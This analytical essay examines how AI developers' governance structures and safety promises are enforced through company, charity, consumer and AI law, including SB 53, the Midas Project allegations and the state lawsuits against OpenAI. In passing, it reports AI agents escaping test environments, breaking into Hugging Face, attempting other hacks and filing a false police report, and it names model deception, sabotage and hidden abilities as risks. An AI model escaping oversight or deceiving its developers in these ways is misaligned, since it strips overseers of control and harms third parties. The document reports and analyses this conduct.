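In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who helped design the trust described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the new filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to take over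 only once enough founders have left.

If that reading is right, the trust is weakest against the people its directors are most likely to disagree with. The founders include the chief executive and the president, and the directors may one day need to stop their plans. Employees could act as a check on them, since many joined because of the mission and could refuse to go along. But an employee with $5 million of shares would lose $1 million if a delay cut the share price by 20%. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 analysis in the Harvard Law Review, argued that AI companies had been protecting their missions from shareholders when other groups around the company, including employees paid in equity, might be the bigger threat.

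### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that people appointed to guard a mission may do too little, but they also worry that these guardians may do too much. The guardians answer to nobody, and no company can write a bonus scheme that rewards them for benefiting humanity. They may both harm investors and set back their own mission.

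Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. In 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, before the old licence had run out, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors' attempt to end the sales made them harder to end.

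In the other example, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit tried to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, apparently in part because they thought the safety mission required it. He soon returned, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later started ventures that could compete with it.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have let such guardians overrule investors in a sharp conflict of this kind, and two of the three had a public disaster. Those two cases show that guardians can backfire, but they are too few to show how often. Ben & Jerry's arrangement also lasted twenty years before its disaster. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's failsafe may explain why the company had avoided a similar disaster, but they acknowledge that trustees who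 know they can be dismissed will find it harder to stand up for the mission.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers what might go wrong. Anthropic's filing warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On the filing's cover, Anthropic calls its governance structure "novel", refers readers to the related risks, and mentions its directors' duty to balance different interests.

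These warnings help the mission because an investor who has read them can hardly claim to have been misled if the board gives up profit for safety. But they don't commit the board to doing so. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible. A company is unlikely to emphasize its readiness to lose money in a prospectus, so the filing's wording is only modest evidence of how Anthropic would behave. It is still worth comparing with what the company tells everyone else.

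Google's 2004 prospectus included the motto "Don't be evil", which wasn't legally binding and which critics have since accused Google of abandoning. Anthropic's public benefit is written into its charter, which gives it more legal weight than a motto. But the few listed companies with a similar legal form, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller and have never had to decide whether to release something that might endanger the public.

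### OpenAI and the attorneys general

Charity law gives state attorneys general a role in protecting OpenAI's mission, but not Anthropic's. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American states expect their attorneys general to make sure that charities use their assets for the purposes they were set up for. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because it is incorporated there, and California's because it is based there.

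In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and free it from the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have received shares and spent the money from them on separate charitable projects, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to raise investment. After public opposition and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. Delaware's attorney general endorsed the memorandum, which sets out OpenAI's current structure.

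The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, came out of this with about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion. That was slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, as Gadinis (2026) sets out in slides for a law class. The Foundation's control comes from its right to appoint and remove the company's directors, not from the size of its stake. The attorneys general also obtained several conditions:

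- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh the shareholders' money against it.
- A safety committee at the Foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The head of that committee sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

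The first condition is much stronger than Delaware's ordinary rule. Under that rule, a board must balance three interests and can defend a risky launch by pointing to the profit, but OpenAI's directors can't legally use that defence on a question of safety. They can still decide that the launch is safe, or argue that the mission requires it because a company that falls behind its rivals can't influence how AGI turns out. When OpenAI made the agreement, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

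An attorney general can act without owning shares, the requirement that keeps the public out of the Delaware lawsuits. But the public can't make an attorney general act. Attorneys general are elected officials with many other cases, and someone with different priorities may hold the office when enforcement is needed. The terms of the agreement could also change. Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI would ask to modify the agreement if the company's structure made it harder to sell shares at a reasonable price.

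### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it in its early years, tried to enforce the charitable mission himself by suing OpenAI and Sam Altman over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

An advisory jury, whose findings the judge could accept or reject, found that Musk had brought his charity claims too late. The judge agreed, which ended the case without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. If a higher court disagreed about the timing, a court would still have to try that question. The verdict is therefore no evidence either way for scoring OpenAI's promises.

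The case also shows one reason missions are hard to enforce through the courts. Legal deadlines suit events with a date, like a missed payment, but a company can drift from its purpose over many years. Suppose the law allows three years to sue, and a charity moves away from its mission in six small steps, one a year. Six months after the last step, when the pattern is obvious, the first three are already too old to challenge. Someone who sued after the first step would have been in time, but would have struggled to convince a court that one small change betrayed the mission.

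### Does the structure change what companies do?

Lévesque doubts that any of these arrangements makes companies keep their missions. She compares Alphabet, an ordinary corporation; OpenAI, a changing mixture of charity and business; and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust. If legal structure mattered much, the three should behave differently when mission and money conflict. But in her view, each resolves "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

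She proposes the cost of building AI as the mechanism. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, falls due in the twelve months after September, which is more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, both without a general vote, but suppliers can have influence without votes if their contracts determine when the company can draw on financing and what happens when it misses a payment. Zinner points out that nobody has shown a supplier using those rights to pressure Anthropic. Even if every supplier were friendly, the bills would make a long pause expensive.

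The record of broken and rewritten promises fits her argument fairly well. Google deleted its list of excluded applications, OpenAI dissolved the team to which it had promised computing power, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped that commitment. The trust did not prevent the change, but outsiders don't know whether the trustees objected or were persuaded that a unilateral pause would make the world less safe.

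But "any tensions" is a strong claim, and OpenAI has been an exception twice. In 2023 its directors fired a successful chief executive, which risked wiping out the investors. Directors chosen by those investors would have been very unlikely to do this. The firing lasted only days, largely because employees and investors wanted him back, so a company's structure can make people act against financial interest, but that may not be enough. The second exception has lasted longer. OpenAI's leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's control to raise money, but the nonprofit still has control because two public officials outside the company had the power to object.

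The best reply to Lévesque is that company structure matters mainly in rare conflicts. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have taken the public into account.

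Ordinary corporations and public benefit corporations differ less in everyday decisions. An ordinary corporation's directors can already delay a product for safety by arguing that a scandal would hurt later profits, and courts rarely second-guess them. That argument stops working when someone offers cash for the whole company. If a bidder offers $2.4 trillion for a developer worth $1.6 trillion and plans to close its safety team, the prospect of later profits is unlikely to justify refusing an extra $800 billion today. A public benefit corporation's directors could refuse or accept the bid, and in either case a court would ask only whether their decision was informed, disinterested and within reason.

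Anthropic's founders could use their share to vote down a merger without relying on the statute. The legal form and the trust would matter more if the founders wanted to sell, because the board must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic says it designed the trust for "key junctures" where its decisions would have effects far beyond the company (Anthropic), which is consistent with the trust having had little visible effect so far.

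It also makes the reply hard to test. If a conflict this serious arises once a decade at each company, a researcher who watched three companies for five years would expect to see one or two. Lévesque's comparison could be right about hundreds of ordinary decisions and miss the one that the structure exists to handle. Her critics, however, can't point to a takeover bid at an AI developer that a trust or a public benefit charter has defeated.

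Gadinis argues more narrowly in his slides that the legal form decides who has authority over safety but never directs how they use it, which both sides could accept. A scorer can check whether the trust has filled its board seats and whether OpenAI's safety committee still has a chair who is independent of the company's board. To learn whether either body has changed a decision, a scorer would need meeting minutes, which neither company publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI could disclose how often these bodies objected to management's plans and what happened next, perhaps a year later to protect trade secrets. Years with no objections might mean that management had behaved well or that nobody was willing to confront it, but even one objection that delayed a profitable launch would be evidence against Lévesque's argument.

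## Enforcing safety claims through consumer and AI law

Unlike company and charity law, which regulate how directors make decisions, consumer law regulates what a company tells the public. A developer that advertises safety it doesn't provide may have deceived its customers, whatever is in its charter. Ten American states sued OpenAI in 2026, partly on this basis. Since January 2026, a California law has also required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

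### When a claim becomes deceptive

Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has considered a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that would affect their decisions. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. In 2014, for example, it accused Snapchat of deceiving users by telling them that their messages would disappear, although recipients could easily save them. State laws use similar tests.

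A promise is harder to challenge as deceptive than a description of the present, because a company can make a promise sincerely and break it later. If OpenAI's leaders were sincere when they promised a fifth of their computing power to safety research in July 2023, and changed their minds the next year, they broke a commitment but may not have deceived anyone. A plaintiff would have to show, mostly from internal emails, that they never intended to keep the promise, had no good reason to think they could, or kept repeating it after they had given up on it.

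Companies usually aren't liable for vague praise of their own products. Lawyers call it puffery, meaning a boast so general or exaggerated that no reasonable customer would treat it as a fact. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the slogan of the pizza chain Papa John's, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", was puffery on its own but became a factual claim when it ran alongside advertisements comparing the chain's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut, which had sued, still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.

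"Trustworthy" is usually puffery too, since a court has no agreed way to find it false. A developer that said "doctors found our model trustworthy in 95% of cases" would face a much greater legal risk. But grand language can still lead to legal action. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled and paid $193,000.

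Four of OpenAI's own statements, in order from the hardest to the easiest to challenge, show how much the wording matters:

1. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". This is an aim with no date or test, so a court would probably treat it as puffery.
2. Sam Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", as quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Nobody expects to find experts in a pocket, but a customer might reasonably expect expert-level answers, and researchers can test those.
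3. OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). "Industry-leading" is vague, but anyone can check whether rival products have parental controls.
4. An OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, "completed our full testing and governance process". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the remark. It describes a past event, so the company's records should show whether it is true.

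### A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks

The last of those statements also falls under a newer law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A hundred thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion calculations a second, would reach this total in under twelve days. Most of the law's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

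Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what protections it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it secures model weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

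When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments under the framework and their results. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

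SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that these bans don't cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception while the bill was in the California Assembly.

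The law therefore lets companies choose most of their own rules but requires them to follow the ones they choose. This partly answers the complaint that voluntary principles carry no penalty, but SB 53 does little to ensure that a company's framework is adequate.

SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers only a small part of what developers promise. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds. A developer could break this law by falsely claiming that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but a state would need consumer law to challenge a false claim that a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager.

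Only California's attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which apply to large developers and depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 12 minutes on average.

Consumer law can impose larger penalties than AI law. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can seek only $2,500 per violation, but a single campaign can contain a huge number of violations. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California's courts counted each misleading message Johnson & Johnson sent to doctors and patients as a separate violation and ordered the company to pay $302 million.

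### A dispute about one condition

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said this was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

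The Midas Project reads the requirement for extra safeguards as covering any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI reads it as covering only those that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex poses high cybersecurity risk but lacks this autonomy, so the two readings give different answers for it.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model, where it wrote that the safeguards apply when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. This criticism is fair even if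 OpenAI always meant what it now says, because a reader of the framework couldn't have known which models would get the safeguards.

OpenAI could also lose on its own reading. Long-range autonomy is a construct, and OpenAI admits that it has no definitive measure of it. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Nolan reports the Midas Project's objection that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If so, OpenAI would need to explain why its substitute tests were a better measure than those benchmarks. Whether OpenAI kept a legal commitment could therefore depend on the validity of an indicator it chose.

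The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it complied with the law, if its reading was reasonable. But the exception covers statements, and SB 53 separately penalises failing to follow the framework. A court could decide that OpenAI honestly believed it was complying but was still in breach. It could also decide that a company shouldn't be penalised for breaking a rule with two reasonable readings. No court has ruled on either question. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

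Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, which can choose their own plans and change them when necessary. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by adding the words "and long-range autonomy" to the framework and publishing its reasons for the change.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). For each kind, the company will assign the model a tier from one to three, which determines the protections the model needs.

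The Midas Project pointed out in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. By the group's count, OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in a year. OpenAI had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test two months earlier.

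OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This suggests that OpenAI sees the newer document as a guide to its existing practices rather than a new set of tests, but OpenAI didn't explain where the tiers are.

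This allegation is easier to judge than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether OpenAI published a tier. Outsiders can't see whether it assigned tiers privately. If it did, it may have followed its framework but failed to publish the results; otherwise, it may have failed to follow the framework at all. SB 53 covers both failures, but the second would be worse, since the tiers are supposed to determine which protections a model gets.

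The maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations. A court could treat three releases without tiers as three violations, with a maximum fine of $3 million. If each release lacked four tiers and the court counted every missing tier separately, there could be twelve violations, with a maximum of $12 million. Neither amount would matter much to OpenAI financially, so the reputational damage from a court finding would probably be the greater deterrent.

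### New York, Illinois and Europe

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York's governor signed the state's version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's. The European Union's AI Act applies to more models and allows much larger fines.

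| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
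| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| Who can act | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office for oversight | European Commission |

For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information.

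Developers can show that they meet the European duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under the code, signatories are expected to define tiers of risk. The code covers the same four kinds of risk as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so OpenAI very likely wrote that document for Europe as well as California. But signatories send their full frameworks and risk reports to the Commission, and publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. A European official may therefore know much more than a Californian voter about whether a company follows its framework, and the voter has to rely on the official to act.

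### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deceived people by marketing ChatGPT as trustworthy, reliable and safe, including for teenagers. The state's examples include advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and social media posts about managing users' healthcare. Florida says the advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information.

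The complaint also quotes OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity and its statement that safety is "core to our mission". OpenAI could reasonably call the mission puffery. Its assurances to parents are a better target, because parents might rely on them when letting a child use a product, and because Florida can compare them with how the product works. For example, Florida says the free version of ChatGPT had no way to check ages. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that OpenAI said it had built a tool that predicts users' ages and gives anyone whose age is uncertain a more protective version. A court can find out what the tool did, when OpenAI introduced it and how often it failed.

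Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than it looks. The state cites a finding that AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events, but the study covered several companies' chatbots, so the figure isn't ChatGPT's error rate. It also cites research in which people who used AI to diagnose an illness were wrong as often as people who didn't. This counts against a claim that ChatGPT is as good as an expert, but doesn't by itself show that using it made people less safe. In a more worrying case from the same research, two people described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage and only one was told to seek emergency care.

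The most serious allegations concern deaths. Florida says that ChatGPT helped a 16-year-old plan his suicide, and that it told a gunman when a student union was busiest and how to operate his weapon. These allegations are mainly about what the product did, and ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance as well as deception. Florida could win on negligence without proving that any advertisement was false, so anyone using the result to score OpenAI's honesty would need to check which claims succeeded.

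Eight more states sued in their own courts on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Newsroom America, they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot coaches people to commit suicide.

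OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls, its reminders to take breaks and the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August 2026. It also said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". A safety feature added in August can't make an earlier assurance true, though it may reduce what a court orders OpenAI to change. OpenAI could also point to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. Whether a small notice corrects the impression left by an advertisement depends on what a reasonable user would understand from both.

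These lawsuits could be costly. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that they followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. That is 18,000 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments the models couldn't escape. According to the state, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told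 it days later.

California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody can turn this number into a failure rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, but the deception claim doesn't need a rate. The exact words and dates of each assurance will matter a great deal. If OpenAI told people that someone was always watching, a few unnoticed escapes would make that statement misleading. The state would have a harder case if OpenAI said only that it monitored its tests and worked to contain the models.

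OpenAI told reporters that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), it added that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a good argument for regulating the other laboratories too, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI's own statements were true.

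The complaint's title page cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53, possibly because SB 53 is a poor fit for an attack that injured nobody. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Consumer law doesn't require death or injury, and a nuisance claim lets the state ask a court to make OpenAI change its testing as well as pay a fine.

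California can also demand documents, which METR's investigators could not. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with only a little public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state has so far learned less about some matters than it wanted, despite its legal powers, and may need a judge to order OpenAI to provide more.

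Four nonprofits filed a broader lawsuit on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants, and the groups want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The complaint opens with the actions of AI agents rather than the companies' statements about them. Besides the Hugging Face attack, it describes an attempt to hack a university library, access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the police in Philadelphia.

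The nonprofits can do this because California's law covers unlawful and unfair business practices as well as misleading ones. But private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatens its mission, which may help these groups. A judge might still hesitate to halt an industry's research under a statute written for business disputes. A narrower order, such as one to isolate tests better, seems more achievable.

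As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether any of these allegations were true. A scorer should record them as allegations, alongside OpenAI's answers, and not count ten states' lawsuits as ten independent findings. The eight October lawsuits make closely related arguments, so they could fail for the same reason.

### Would liability make promises vaguer?

A cautious company may prefer to make vague promises if only precise ones can lead to a lawsuit. A reader of the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* worried that the law's ban on misleading statements would encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

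Suppose a developer can choose between "we test every model for dangerous abilities before our staff use it" and "we take internal testing seriously". The precise sentence would bring in $5 million of extra business, but there is a 10% chance somebody at the company will break the rule. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is at most $100,000, so the precise promise is worth making. If a court could instead fine the company $2,500 for each of the 100,000 customers who read the sentence, the total would be $250 million and the expected cost $25 million, so the company's lawyers would insist on the vague sentence.

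Small fines have the opposite weakness. If skipping a test would let the company launch early and earn another $3 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't stop it, even if it were certain to be caught. Raising the fine makes companies more likely to keep precise promises but less likely to make them.

A law can avoid this trade-off by requiring precise promises. SB 53 does so in part, because large developers must address their risk thresholds and security, but little in the law stops them from writing "we consider a range of factors". Europe's code goes further by asking for defined tiers. Liability doesn't always produce vagueness. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework after SB 53 took effect, and the framework's promise of four tiers per model is unusually easy to check. The Midas Project could make its September allegation only because OpenAI had been so specific.

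Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence on the other side, because Anthropic gave other reasons and had already put its SB 53 commitments in a separate document. The risk of separate documents is that a company can put modest promises in the one the law enforces and ambitious ones in the one customers read. The ban on misleading statements limits this risk, because it covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, including in interviews.

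### How far the rules should go

In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53's approach, which they call "trust but verify". Companies know most about the technology, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check what they say. The researchers think this suits a field where rules written too early may lock in bad methods, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

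They don't think SB 53 is enough. They want California to build up organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They also list choices the state still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework must be. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why detail matters, since one more sentence in OpenAI's framework would have settled what the framework required.

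Checking is the less developed half of the approach. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, and the companies themselves write the summaries that the Office of Emergency Services receives. When OpenAI released three models without publishing risk tiers, a nonprofit publicly raised the alarm. A volunteer watchdog can notice that a page is missing from a website, but it probably wouldn't notice if a company reported completing a test it never ran.

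Opponents of stricter rules have several reasonable arguments. A fixed list of tests could be out of date within a year. Compulsory audits might keep smaller companies out of the market. A company that operates in fifty states could face fifty definitions of a serious incident. Altman called for federal regulation on the day the September allegations appeared. A single national law would solve the problem of conflicting definitions, but it could also replace strong state rules with weak ones.

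Stricter liability could also discourage honesty. California used OpenAI's admission about its 80 incidents as evidence against the company, which may make other developers less willing to disclose theirs. Aviation regulators reduce this problem by treating reported mistakes more leniently than hidden ones. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as it wasn't a crime and didn't cause an accident. California could offer developers a similar arrangement for escaped agents and failed tests, and keep its largest fines for companies that conceal them.
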